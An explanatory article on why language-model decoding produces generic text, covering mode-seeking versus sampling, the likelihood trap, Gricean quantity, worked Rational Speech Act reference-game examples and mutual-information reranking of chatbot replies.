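# Informativity and the Rational Speech Act model as a remedy for generic text from language models

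## Why the likeliest text is often dull

Neural text generators are computer programs that write by estimating which words are likely to come next. They include chatbots, translation systems, summarisers and programs that caption photographs, and their output is often fluent but uninformative. One family of remedies comes from the theory of conversation. These remedies score a text by its informativity, which is how much it raises the probability a listener assigns to what the speaker has in mind. A caption scores well if someone who reads it can pick the right photograph out of several. The best-known formal version is the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of how speakers and listeners reason about one another.

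Whether such a score helps depends on what makes the text dull. A generator first learns probabilities and then uses them to produce text, and either stage can be the cause.

### From probabilities to text

The core of a generator is a language model. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. For three words:

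P(w1, w2, w3) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2)

Developers train a language model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to give a huge collection of human writing the highest probability they can. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in this objective refers to the world, so a high probability means "typical" and not "correct". No term refers to a reader either. The objective rewards a model for matching how often people write a sentence in a given context, regardless of whether anyone learns anything from it.

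Decoding is the separate step of choosing the words. One approach is to search for the most probable text, called the mode. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can miss the most probable text, because a very probable word may follow a less probable one. Beam search reduces that risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as extending several partial texts at once and keeping those with the highest total probability. The finished texts are ranked in an N-best list, and another score can be used to choose among them.

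Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability, instead of searching for the most probable text. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per word, each as long as the word's probability, so the dart lands on a word with probability 0.45 about 45% of the time. The implausible words together may hold only 3% of the probability at each step, but over 500 tokens pure sampling is almost certain to pick one of them, and a single absurd word can derail everything after it. Practitioners therefore often exclude unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Another adjustment, temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature below 1 favours words that were already likely, and one near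 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

Chat assistants generate text by sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default for programmers who use their models. Beam search still suits translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output.

### Four faults that all get called dull

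Generic output would fit almost any input equally well. A chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" is the standard case.

Underinformative output is true of its input but leaves out what the reader needs. It isn't always generic. For example, a summary of a court ruling that names the parties, the judge and the date but omits who won would fit no other ruling, yet it would be useless to most readers.

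Degeneration is the collapse of a long text into repetition or incoherence. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. The prompt was the opening of a news item about an American football team's unbeaten start to the season. One continuation finished the sentence and then repeated the opening. GPT-2 assigned this continuation a probability about 10^26 times that of a sensible one of the same length.

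Homogeneity is visible only across many answers. If twenty people each ask a chatbot to name a new café and eighteen get the same name, all eighteen may be happy with it.

From here on, each of these terms refers to only one fault, because a remedy that makes a caption more specific would not obviously help twenty café owners get twenty different names.

### The mode and the distribution

Suppose a model has learned that 200 specific replies to a question have a probability of 0.3% each, "I don't know" has 2%, and even rarer replies share the remaining 38%. "I don't know" is the likeliest single reply, nearly seven times as likely as any of the 200 specific ones. Yet those specific replies together hold 200 × 0.3% = 60% of the probability, so a sampler produces one of them three times out of five. Over a hundred such questions, a search for the likeliest reply returns "I don't know" every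 time. Sampling returns it about twice, which is as often as people in the training data gave that answer and too rarely to seem dull.

Temperature moves a sampler between these two behaviours. Leave out the rare 38%, and "I don't know" starts with about 3% of what remains. A temperature of 0.5 applied to whole replies squares each probability and lifts it to about 18%. At 0.25 it reaches about 91%. (Deployed systems apply temperature word by word, so their figures would differ.)

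A model can learn exactly the right distribution and still produce dull text when the decoder picks the most likely output. A flawed training objective and a flawed decoding method need different fixes.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give the general form of this argument. Suppose a task has N equally good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good output then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. If a short sentence has 20 acceptable translations, a good translation remains the most likely output as long as ε is below a third. The abstract of a scientific paper could be written in perhaps 2^100 acceptable ways, so ε must be below 7.9 × 10^-30. Even if only one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfectly trained model's most likely abstract would be a bad one, although sampling from the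 model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws. "I don't know" is a legitimate reply and not an error in the data, but the same arithmetic applies. The more things there are to say, the less probability a stock phrase needs to be the most likely output.

Real models behave as this argument predicts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search for a translation model and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Ordinary beam search had usually failed to find this empty translation, so part of the system's quality came from search errors. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on the language model LLaMA-7B and found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. When it was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one right answer. For Alpaca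 and Guanaco, two versions trained further on full responses to users, the most probable output was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts, mostly open-ended questions.

Sampling gives a much better picture of a translation model than beam search does. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) reports that samples came reasonably close to human translations in length and word choice, whereas beam search output strayed from them and was usually too short. Even a thousand samples per sentence covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. The probability is spread so thinly that the most likely translation is close to arbitrary.

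Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate GPT-2 continuations across a wide range of model probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a turning point and then fell, a pattern known as the likelihood trap. Texts beyond the turning point held less than 0.5% of the total probability, so sampling seldom produces them, but searching for the most probable text does. Since more probable text was better below the turning point, ignoring probability altogether would be a mistake.

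*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that the training objective itself is at fault. Next-word training rewards frequent continuations, which affects content as well as style. Broad emotions are more common in the training data than complicated ones, so generated text drifts towards stock emotions. This seems right about where stock text comes from, but it does not explain why a model would produce more of it than people do, since maximum likelihood training aims to match the frequencies in human writing. Any excess has to come from an imperfect fit, from decoding, or from the further training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Someone who thinks average human writing is already too dull a target can still blame the objective, and changing the decoding method will not address that complaint.

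### Being informative enough, and no more

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) sets out the standard that dull text fails to meet. In two maxims of Quantity, Grice asked speakers to be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws, for example, expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since saying too much might only waste time, but it matters here because a generator scored on informativeness can say too much.

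*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß et al., 2025) tests whether language models give more probability to a cooperative answer than to an uncooperative one. If the question is about lunch, "something edible" says too little and "chicken soup with an extra small silver spoon" says too much. Small models trained on up to 100 million tokens averaged 58% and 59% on the two Quantity maxims, where guessing would score 50%, and 74% on truthfulness. OLMo-1B, trained on three trillion tokens, scored 76% and 83% on the Quantity maxims. One possible reason for the low scores is that an uninformative answer can contain more common words, as "in a cup" may compared with "with milk" when the question is how someone likes their tea. Low scores are not unique to models, since eight children aged six or seven scored 58% and 78% on an earlier version of the test.

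### When the context calls for news

Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, ask whether a model's probabilities shift when the context calls for something newsworthy. Their materials come mainly from a reading experiment by Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021), in *What's new?*. Participants read that cousin Mary is either a boring person who always does the expected thing or a surprising person who never does. They then read that she did a chore with either a usual tool or an odd one, such as digging a hole with a shovel or a fork. Among the 110 readers in the analysis, those told that Mary was surprising read the end of the sentence about 162 milliseconds faster when the tool was odd. Those told that she was boring read it slightly slower when the tool was odd, but the difference was within the noise.

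Liu and colleagues split this pattern into three effects. Let E stand for how expected a tool is in a given context.

- Facilitation: E(surprising, fork) − E(boring, fork) > 0. The surprising context makes the fork easier to process.
- Inhibition: E(boring, shovel) − E(surprising, shovel) > 0. The same context makes the shovel harder.
- Reversal: E(surprising, fork) − E(surprising, shovel) > 0. In the surprising context the fork beats the shovel outright.

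They measured expectedness (E) in nine language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Low surprisal means high expectedness. Besides Mary's character, they tested three cues: a story about a dream, a sentence of the form "What she was digging the hole with was…", and an exchange of text messages.

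With Mary, facilitation was clear, at 1.98 in standardized units, and so was inhibition. No model showed reversal with any cue. The average effect at the target word was −4.593, with an interval from −5.412 to −3.799. The fork's score rose and the shovel's fell, but the shovel's remained higher.

The arithmetic is the same as with "I don't know". Suppose the surprising introduction cuts the probability of "shovel" from 80% to 20%, and the other 80% is spread evenly over a hundred unusual tools. Each of those tools has only 0.8%, so "shovel" is still 25 times as likely as any one of them. Nothing in the context favours a fork over a spoon or a bowling ball, so no single surprising word overtakes the typical one, even though a surprise is more likely overall.

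People have the same problem when they guess the next word. When Rohde and colleagues asked volunteers to fill in the tool, the volunteers almost never guessed the odd tools in the actual sentences, yet readers found those words easy to read. A model that copied human guesses perfectly would therefore fail the reversal test too. The failure comes from assuming that a word's probability measures how well it serves a reader, and searching for the most probable text relies on the same assumption.

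The models' completions support this. Liu and colleagues drew 100 completions per item from five of the models. After the surprising introduction, the entropy of the completions, a measure of their spread, rose from 1.77 to 2.04. In people it had risen further, from 1.62 to 2.56. For the surprising Mary, Llama-3.1-8B produced a bowling ball, a toothpick and a straw, for example, but "shovel" was still its most common completion, so greedy decoding would have chosen it for both Marys.

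In the third experiment, GPT-5 and two Qwen reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, rated from 0 to 100 how well a continuation fitted. All three effects, including reversal, appeared with every cue except the text messages. They were strongest with Mary, where the cue is most explicit. More reasoning effort made little difference with the subtler cues. In 88% of their reasoning summaries for the "What she was digging…" sentences, the models concluded that the odd tool did not fit. One Qwen model, tested on a larger set of items, showed no reversal for those sentences. The ratings are not a direct counterpart of reading times, because a model also has to interpret the question and produce an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that giving the surprising Mary a shovel contradicts her introduction as well as being dull, which may inflate the effect.

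Rohde and colleagues trace the human pattern to two probabilities that a next-word model combines into one. The first is how likely a situation is, and the second is how likely a speaker would be to report it. The probability of a remark is the product of the two. In their example, someone looks into a room and announces that it is full of air, people or zombies. Nobody would mention the air because every room has it, while zombies are in almost no rooms but anyone who saw them would certainly say so. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model of human comprehension needs both probabilities, but they leave open how to estimate the second.

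## The Rational Speech Act model and its tests on people

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model estimates how likely a speaker is to say something in a given situation, if the situation is small enough to write out in full. Psychologists have mostly tested it with reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener has to pick the right one.

### The model step by step

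The model describes three imaginary people, each of whom reasons about the one before.

The literal listener (L0) takes words at face value. On hearing a word u, this listener rules out every object the word doesn't fit and divides the probability equally among the rest:

L0(o | u) = 1 / (number of objects that u fits) if u fits object o, and 0 otherwise

The pragmatic speaker (S1) wants the literal listener to end up with the right object, and would also rather avoid words that take effort. The two aims combine in a utility, U, which determines how often the speaker uses each word:

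U(u, o) = log L0(o | u) − cost(u)

S1(u | o) ∝ exp(α × U(u, o))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each word's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all available words.

The pragmatic listener (L1) hears a word and works out which object would have led such a speaker to choose it:

L1(o | u) ∝ S1(u | o) × P(o)

P(o) is the prior, the probability that the speaker means object o before anyone has spoken. An object that catches the eye has a high prior.

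RSA modellers use the literal listener to tie the calculation to what the words mean, and Degen (2023) notes in *The Rational Speech Act Framework* that they do not claim such listeners exist. Text generators mainly use the speaker's equation, because its term log L0(o | u) measures how well a text u leads a listener to the right object o.

### One game worked out

The objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word out of "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The literal listener assigns these probabilities:

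| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If α is 1 and all costs are zero, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker uses each word in proportion to its number in the table. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. These add up to 3/2, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the green square, the speaker says "green" with probability 2/3 and "square" with probability 1/3. No word applies only to the blue square, so the speaker says "blue" or "square" with probability 1/2 each.

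Suppose the pragmatic listener hears "blue" and considered all three objects equally likely beforehand. A speaker who meant the blue square would have said "blue" with probability 1/2, and one who meant the blue circle with probability 1/3. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives 3/5 for the blue square and 2/5 for the blue circle. The listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available, "circle".

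Alpha sets how consistently the speaker picks the best word. When alpha is near 0, the speaker chooses among the true words at random. When alpha is 4, the score of "blue" for the blue circle falls to (1/2)^4 = 1/16 while the score of "circle" stays at 1, so the speaker says "circle" with probability 16/17. A listener who hears "blue" then assigns the blue square a probability of 17/19, or about 89%.

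The cost term can reverse this. If "circle" has a cost of log 2, about 0.69, its utility drops to that of "blue", and the speaker uses the two words equally often at any alpha. At a cost of 1, raising alpha from 1 to 4 makes the speaker less informative, lowering the probability of "circle" from 42% to 23%. This happens because alpha multiplies the whole utility, including the cost, whereas lambda, the informativity weight in a neural generator, applies only to the listener term.

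The set of alternative utterances matters just as much. Without "circle" in the vocabulary, a speaker who means the blue circle can say only "blue", while a speaker who means the blue square still chooses equally between "blue" and "square". A listener who hears "blue" now gives the blue circle a probability of 2/3, the reverse of the earlier guess, although the word and the objects are the same. The equations don't determine which utterances belong in the set, so someone has to supply it. Degen counts this freedom as a strength because researchers can test which set best explains people's choices.

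### What people do in the game

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the model and tested it in an online experiment with 745 people. Each person saw three objects that varied in two of three features (colour, shape and texture) and answered one question by dividing 100 points among the options. In the speaker group, 206 people bet on which word someone would use for a marked object. In the listener group, 263 people read a word and bet on which object it referred to. Another 276 people learned only that the speaker had used a word they did not know, and their bets on the object gave the model's prior. According to *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Frank and Goodman fixed alpha at 1 and gave every word the same cost, so they had no parameters to tune.

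The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at r = 0.98 and with the listeners' at r = 0.99. The prior alone barely correlated with the listeners' bets (r = 0.19). Some cases were trivial because the word fit only one object. After Frank and Goodman removed predictions of 0 and 100, the listener correlation was 0.87.

A high correlation does not show that listeners reason about speakers, since a simpler listener might fit just as well. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared the RSA listener with a baseline listener who combines the word's literal meaning with the prior and never considers what else the speaker could have said. This baseline is the RSA listener with alpha set to 0. They calculated that only about 17% of Frank and Goodman's trials were like the game above, where reasoning about the speaker can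 single out an object.

Their first experiment had 3,374 participants and 24 conditions, again with one question per person. RSA's predictions correlated with the listeners' choices at 0.87, and the baseline's at 0.89. Without the trivial predictions, the correlations were 0.52 for RSA and 0.61 for the baseline. The baseline's lead was statistically significant in both comparisons.

Sikos and colleagues ran the worked game with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. With equal priors, RSA at alpha 1 predicts that 60% of listeners will choose the blue boot when they hear either "blue" or "boot".

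| Experiment | Chose the blue boot on hearing "blue" | Chose the blue boot on hearing "boot" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3, with a story about defusing a bomb | 61% | 37% |

The bomb story was meant to make people care about the answer, and they did rate the task as more engaging, but it didn't help with "boot". The later results for "blue" are close to the prediction, while those for "boot" fall on the opposite side of one half from the prediction. Qing and Franke had earlier found the same difference between colour and shape words. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, so a bare adjective makes them wonder why the speaker chose it. The basic model doesn't distinguish nouns from adjectives.

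In other conditions, salience outweighed reasoning about the speaker. In one, the objects were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word was "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt", so reasoning about the speaker favours the boots. But 69% of people in the prior group picked the mitt, the odd one out. With that prior, RSA predicts that 58% of listeners will choose the mitt and the baseline predicts 69%, while 79% actually did. RSA predicts the most popular choice correctly here only because the prior outweighs the part of the model that represents reasoning.

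The speaker half of the model did much better. Speakers' choices correlated with its predictions at 0.93, and they were even more informative than alpha 1 implies. Of the 71 people who had to identify the blue mitt, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue". The prediction is 67% at alpha 1 and 94% at alpha 4. (A correlation can be high even when the predicted percentages are too timid, since it only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together.)

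This split matters for text generators because a generator acts as the speaker. A reader who never thinks about alternatives still benefits when a caption has "circle" instead of "blue". A generator that used "blue" for the blue square and relied on the reader to infer the shape would often fail.

### Later evidence

Degen's review, published two years after the re-evaluation by Sikos and colleagues, does not rebut it and cites it only as evidence that priors are decisive in simple reference games. The review argues for RSA on the basis of the range of language the model covers, and its running example has no objects to point at.

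Alex had four cookies and may have eaten any number of them. "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true if Alex ate all four, but a literal listener who hears it gives that case a probability of only 1/4, compared with 1 after hearing "all". At alpha 1, a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 4/5 and "some" with probability 1/5. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" lowers the probability that Alex ate all four from 1/4 to 1/16. With ten cookies, "some" would be a less informative description of eating all of them, and the speaker would say "all" with probability 10/11.

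Older theories held that a listener either infers "not all" from "some" or doesn't. Experiments have found that people draw the inference to varying degrees, which fits a model that gives probabilities. But early evidence suggests that prior beliefs affect how people read "some" less than the equations predict, whereas in the reference games they affected the answer more.

Degen also describes how informativity depends on the question being asked. If someone only wants to know whether Alex ate any cookies, "some" and "all" answer equally well, so the speaker has no reason to prefer "all". In this version of the model, the speaker's utility depends on the probability the listener assigns to the right answer, rather than to the exact number of cookies eaten. A score that ignores the reader's question can therefore reward detail the reader doesn't need.

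People may also differ in how deeply they reason. Franke and Degen's *Reasoning in Reference Games* (2016) compares models of individuals with models of a whole population to infer which types of speaker and listener are common. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) extends the question to what listeners assume about the speaker, with children and adults as speakers. If listeners adjust to the speaker, a weak average result need not mean that nobody reasons.

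### Why people say more than they need to

When a small blue pin is next to a big blue pin and a big red pin, "the small pin" is enough to identify it, yet people often say "the small blue pin". In an earlier study by van Gompel and colleagues, speakers added an unnecessary colour 79% of the time when size was enough, but an unnecessary size only 7% of the time when colour was enough. Both additions go against Grice's advice not to say more than the exchange requires.

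The basic model can't explain this. "Small" and "small blue" both lead the literal listener to the right pin with probability 1, so the speaker uses them equally often, or uses "small" more often if the extra word has a cost.

Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, drop the assumption that a word either fits an object or doesn't. People disagree about what counts as small more than about what counts as blue. In their illustration, a size word fits a suitable object to degree 0.8 and an unsuitable one to degree 0.2, while for colour words the figures are 0.99 and 0.01. The fit of a phrase is the product of the fits of its words. The listener now gives the small blue pin 48% on hearing "small" and 50% on hearing "small blue". For the big red pin, "red" gives 57% and "big red" only 52%. So the colour helps and the size doesn't. (These published percentages come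 from exponentiating the degrees of fit first. The paper's own equation uses them directly, which gives 67% and 80% for the small pin and 98.0% and 98.8% for the red one. Colour still helps far more than size.)

A gap of two percentage points is enough to produce a clear preference if speakers consistently favor the more informative phrase. With no cost and a weight of 30 on informativity, the speaker says "small blue" 79% of the time and "small" 21%. That weight isn't comparable with the alpha of 4 above, because graded meanings make the differences between words smaller.

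Degen and colleagues tested the idea by having 58 pairs of people play a reference game through a chat box, where speakers could type whatever they liked. Speakers added unnecessary colours far more often than unnecessary sizes, and did so more when the other objects varied more in colour. With five fitted parameters, the model's predicted proportions of each kind of description correlated with the observed proportions at r = 0.99. The model's estimated penalties for mentioning size and colour were both close to zero.

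A second experiment used fruit and vegetables in usual and unusual colours. People rated a yellow banana 0.98 out of 1 as an example of "banana", a brown one 0.66 and a blue one 0.42. The less typical the item, the more often speakers named its colour, even when there was only one banana on the screen. Speakers sometimes left out "yellow" when there were two bananas, presumably because a listener would assume they meant the ordinary one. Including utterance cost in the model again did not improve its fit.

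Word length did matter in the third experiment, where speakers chose between words such as "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". They almost never used the most general word (under 2% of descriptions), even when it was enough to identify the object. They favoured the specific word when another dog was present, but less so when that word was long, so they chose "dog" over "chihuahua" more often than over "pug". A model that penalised longer words fitted far better than one that did not.

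How much detail people add also depends on whom they are addressing. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes work by Tal and colleagues in which parents used more explicit expressions with younger children, and adults did the same when telling a story to a second-language learner. It also reports three experiments with human and computer partners. In one, participants gave more redundant descriptions to the computer partner than to the human one, such as "the blue square" when the screen showed only one square. In all three, participants copied their partner, giving more redundant descriptions when the partner did.

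The speaker in the theory therefore weighs information against cost instead of maximising information alone. An apparently redundant word can be useful when it makes a misunderstanding less likely. Under graded meanings, every further adjective that fits the target better than its neighbours slightly raises the probability the listener assigns to the target, so without a cost the speaker would keep adding adjectives. Cost could look negligible in the first two experiments because the model compared descriptions of at most two words.

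### From three objects to a neural generator

The worked game has four utterances, and the speaker's equation sums a score over all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^94 different texts of 20 tokens. No computer can score them all, so a neural version must either rank a short list of candidates or apply the reasoning to one piece of the text at a time. Degen points out that most RSA models evaluate whole utterances, although people start speaking before they have planned the sentence.

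The literal listener also needs replacing, because a researcher can write down which words fit which objects in the game but not for all of English. Monroe and Potts (2015), in *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model*, learned the meanings from data instead. Their data were descriptions that people had written to pick out one piece of furniture or one face from among seven others, reduced to lists of attributes such as "blue" and "small". They began the chain with a speaker trained on these descriptions, derived the listener from it, and then adjusted the whole chain to make the final speaker's choices match people's.

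This lets the model learn habits that informativity alone doesn't explain. People tend to mention that someone is a person, although this rules nobody out, and a pure RSA model gives a speaker no reason to do so. In a small demonstration, the trained speaker learned this habit and still added "glasses" when the description would otherwise have been ambiguous. On the full data, it matched people better than the plain classifier or the hand-written RSA model. But a learned listener can learn wrong meanings for words, and a speaker rewarded for guiding it may settle on wording that works only for that listener.

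Monroe and Potts's chain has the shape that neural generators use. The base speaker (S0) is an ordinary generator, and the score of a text u for an input i adds a listener's verdict to it:

score(u) = log S0(u | i) + λ × log L(i | u)

The base speaker's log probability serves as the cost term. It falls with every extra token and every unusual word, so long or strange texts are penalized. If λ is too low, "I don't know" can still score highest, and if it is too high, the listener's score can outweigh fluency.

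The listener's probability, L(i | u), depends on what else the input might have been. In the game, the alternatives are the two other objects. A chatbot's reply or a news summary has no given set of alternatives, so whoever builds the system has to choose the distractors. A caption may need only the word "dog" to distinguish a photograph of a dog from photographs of cars, but it needs the breed to distinguish that photograph from those of other dogs.

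*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to supply the missing alternatives. In its reference game, one component proposes descriptions of the target and another judges whether each description is true of each object. If no description rules out every distractor, the first component adds detail to the best ones, for up to five rounds. Across this and two other tasks, the language models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable as judges, especially when the theory required a formal measure instead of an intuitive one.

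## Mutual information against "I don't know" in chatbots

The neural chatbots of the mid-2010s gave the same few replies to almost everything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles, treating each line as a reply to the line before. Four strings made up 32% of its output: "I don't know", "Oh my god" and two longer sentences beginning with "I don't". Its top reply to both "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". "My name is John" and "Twenty-five" appeared lower on the N-best lists.

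Only 0.45% of the subtitle lines in the training data contained "I don't know", but that was enough to make it the most likely single reply, and beam search returned it far more often than film characters say it. The chatbots, now obsolete, were recurrent networks that read a message one word at a time and were tiny by 2026 standards. But the score that Li and colleagues used to avoid these stock replies is still used, in a slightly different form, with large language models.

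### Rewarding replies that fit only this message

Li and colleagues write S (source) for the message and T (target) for the reply. An ordinary chatbot looks for the reply with the highest log p(T|S). They replaced this with mutual information, a measure that speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s:

log [p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

The right-hand side compares how likely the reply is after this message with how likely it is after any message at all. "I don't know" is about equally likely everywhere, so it scores close to zero. To control the size of the penalty on common replies, Li and colleagues added a weight, lambda:

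log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

In this penalty form of the objective, λ = 0 gives the ordinary score and λ = 1 gives the full mutual information.

Bayes' rule turns it into something more familiar. The rule gives

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

and putting this into the penalty form gives

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can't affect which reply wins. What remains is the listener form:

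(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

Here p(S|T) is the probability that a listener who sees only the reply T assigns to the message S. A listener who reads "I'm good, you?" can guess that the message was something like "How are you doing?", but one who reads "I don't know" can infer almost nothing about the message. The listener form is therefore a pragmatic speaker whose base speaker is the ordinary chatbot and whose listener model guesses the message from the reply.

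The distractors are therefore all the other messages that people send, rather than the two other objects in the reference game. The listener gives common messages a higher prior probability.

These two weights add up to 1, whereas the pragmatic speaker's score in the previous section gave the base speaker a weight of 1. Dividing the listener form by 1 − λ matches that scale and gives the listener a weight of λ/(1 − λ). That weight is 1 when λ is 0.5 and 4 when λ is 0.8. At λ = 1 the base speaker drops out of the score.

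### How a garbled reply wins

Without a base speaker, nothing keeps the output readable. Suppose three replies to a message have the probabilities below. The last two columns show the exponential of the penalty form, p(T|S) / p(T)^λ.

| Reply | Probability given the message | Probability overall | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.14 |
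| A specific reply | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.30 |
| A garbled string | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

In this example, the garbled string scores highest by a wide margin at λ = 1, and the specific reply scores highest at λ = 0.5. "I don't know" scores highest when λ is below about 0.36, and the garbled string scores highest when λ is above about 0.70.

To see why, suppose a listener has to guess which of 10,000 equally likely messages the chatbot received. "I don't know" leaves the probability of the right message at one in 10,000, the specific reply raises it to 0.3%, and the garbled string raises it to 10%. A string that almost never occurs, but occurs a little more often after one particular message, is strong evidence for that message, even if it isn't English. Networks also estimate the probabilities of such strings worst, so the evidence may not be real.

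Li and colleagues reasoned that any λ below 1 should prevent ungrammatical replies from winning, since the base speaker should lower their scores more than the penalty term raises them. They found that ungrammatical replies still won. The same happens in the table, where the garbled string already wins at λ = 0.8.

### Two repairs

In the penalty form, Li and colleagues penalised only the first few words of a reply and scored the rest with the ordinary model. One reason they gave was that the opening words largely determine how a reply continues, so discouraging a stock opening is usually enough. The other was that ungrammatical text tended to appear late in long replies, where the message had less influence on the network and the penalty did the most damage.

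The penalty form can avoid the stock opening and still give a reply that has little to do with the message. The ordinary model answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I don't know what you are talking about", and the penalty form answered it with "I'm the only one in the world". The penalty form's listed replies to "How old are you?" include "Twenty-eight" and "Twenty-four", but also "Long", which is less generic than "I don't know" though hardly more useful.

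The listener form is instead hard to search, because the probability of a message given a reply can be computed only once the reply is complete, and there are far too many possible replies to complete them all. Li and colleagues therefore used the ordinary model to generate an N-best list with a beam of 200, then reranked the list with a second network trained to predict messages from replies. Garbled strings seldom get onto such a list because the ordinary model gives them very low probability.

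But the listener form can only rerank replies that the ordinary model generates. On the subtitles, where the ordinary model was dullest, those replies were dull too, and reranking helped less. BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences with human-written text, rose from 1.28 to 1.44 with the listener form and to 1.74 with the penalty form. Variety, measured as the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of words generated, rose from 1.4% to 3.0% with the listener form and to 6.6% with the penalty form.

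The two forms are mathematically equivalent, so in theory they should pick the same reply. In practice they differ because separate networks estimate the probabilities and each repair limits the search in a different way.

### What the Twitter experiment found

The main test used 23 million snippets of Twitter conversation from the summer of 2012. The last column below gives the average margin by which human judges preferred the listener form to each of the other systems.

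| System | BLEU | Distinct word pairs | Judges' margin for the listener form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 4.31 | .107 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary model, greedy search | 4.51 | .148 | 0.08 |
| Penalty form | 4.86 | .175 | not tested |
| Listener form | 5.22 | .270 | |
| Older statistical translation system | 3.60 | .351 | 0.29 |
| The same, with neural reranking | 4.44 | .358 | 0.28 |

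(The paper's discussion of beam widths gives the listener form a BLEU of 5.90. The figures here are from its results table.)

The listener form beat the ordinary model on every measure. The interval of 0.07 to 0.14 around the judges' margin excludes zero. There are three reasons to discount the result somewhat.

Li and colleagues had five judges compare each pair of replies and told them to prefer the one more specific to the message, which is very close to what the mutual information objective rewards. The automatic score also favoured the objective, because the selection of test conversations favoured interesting replies and the weights had been tuned for BLEU. In a separate test without that instruction, seven judges per reply gave the listener form an average of 3.84 out of 5, but no other system was tested this way for comparison.

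Plain greedy search, which needs no listener, also closed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the gap on each measure. This was a side effect of its missing the most probable reply more often than beam search does.

Finally, the table does not include sampling. Li and colleagues considered it but rejected it, arguing that it is better to find the right objective than to add noise to the wrong one. Their argument is reasonable but assumes the objective was at fault. If the model had learned roughly the right distribution, sampling would have produced "I don't know" about as often as people say it. Chat assistants now use sampling, so the experiment leaves open how much a listener would improve a modern decoder.

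The table also shows that more varied replies are not always better. The translation systems in the bottom rows produced the most varied replies, and the judges liked them least.

### Training with the listener instead of reranking

Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, argued that the earlier work had conflated two faults, a lack of information and a lack of diversity. A chatbot that varies between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest" is diverse but uninformative. One that says "I like music" whenever music comes up, and never "I like jazz", is informative but not diverse. Li and colleagues had already encountered this difference when a standard technique for varying replies gave them different words with the same meaning.

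Zhang and colleagues also objected that Li's chatbot never learned to be informative, because it was trained with ordinary maximum likelihood and used the listener only to choose among finished replies. Their own method, Adversarial Information Maximization (AIM), has a separate training signal for each fault.

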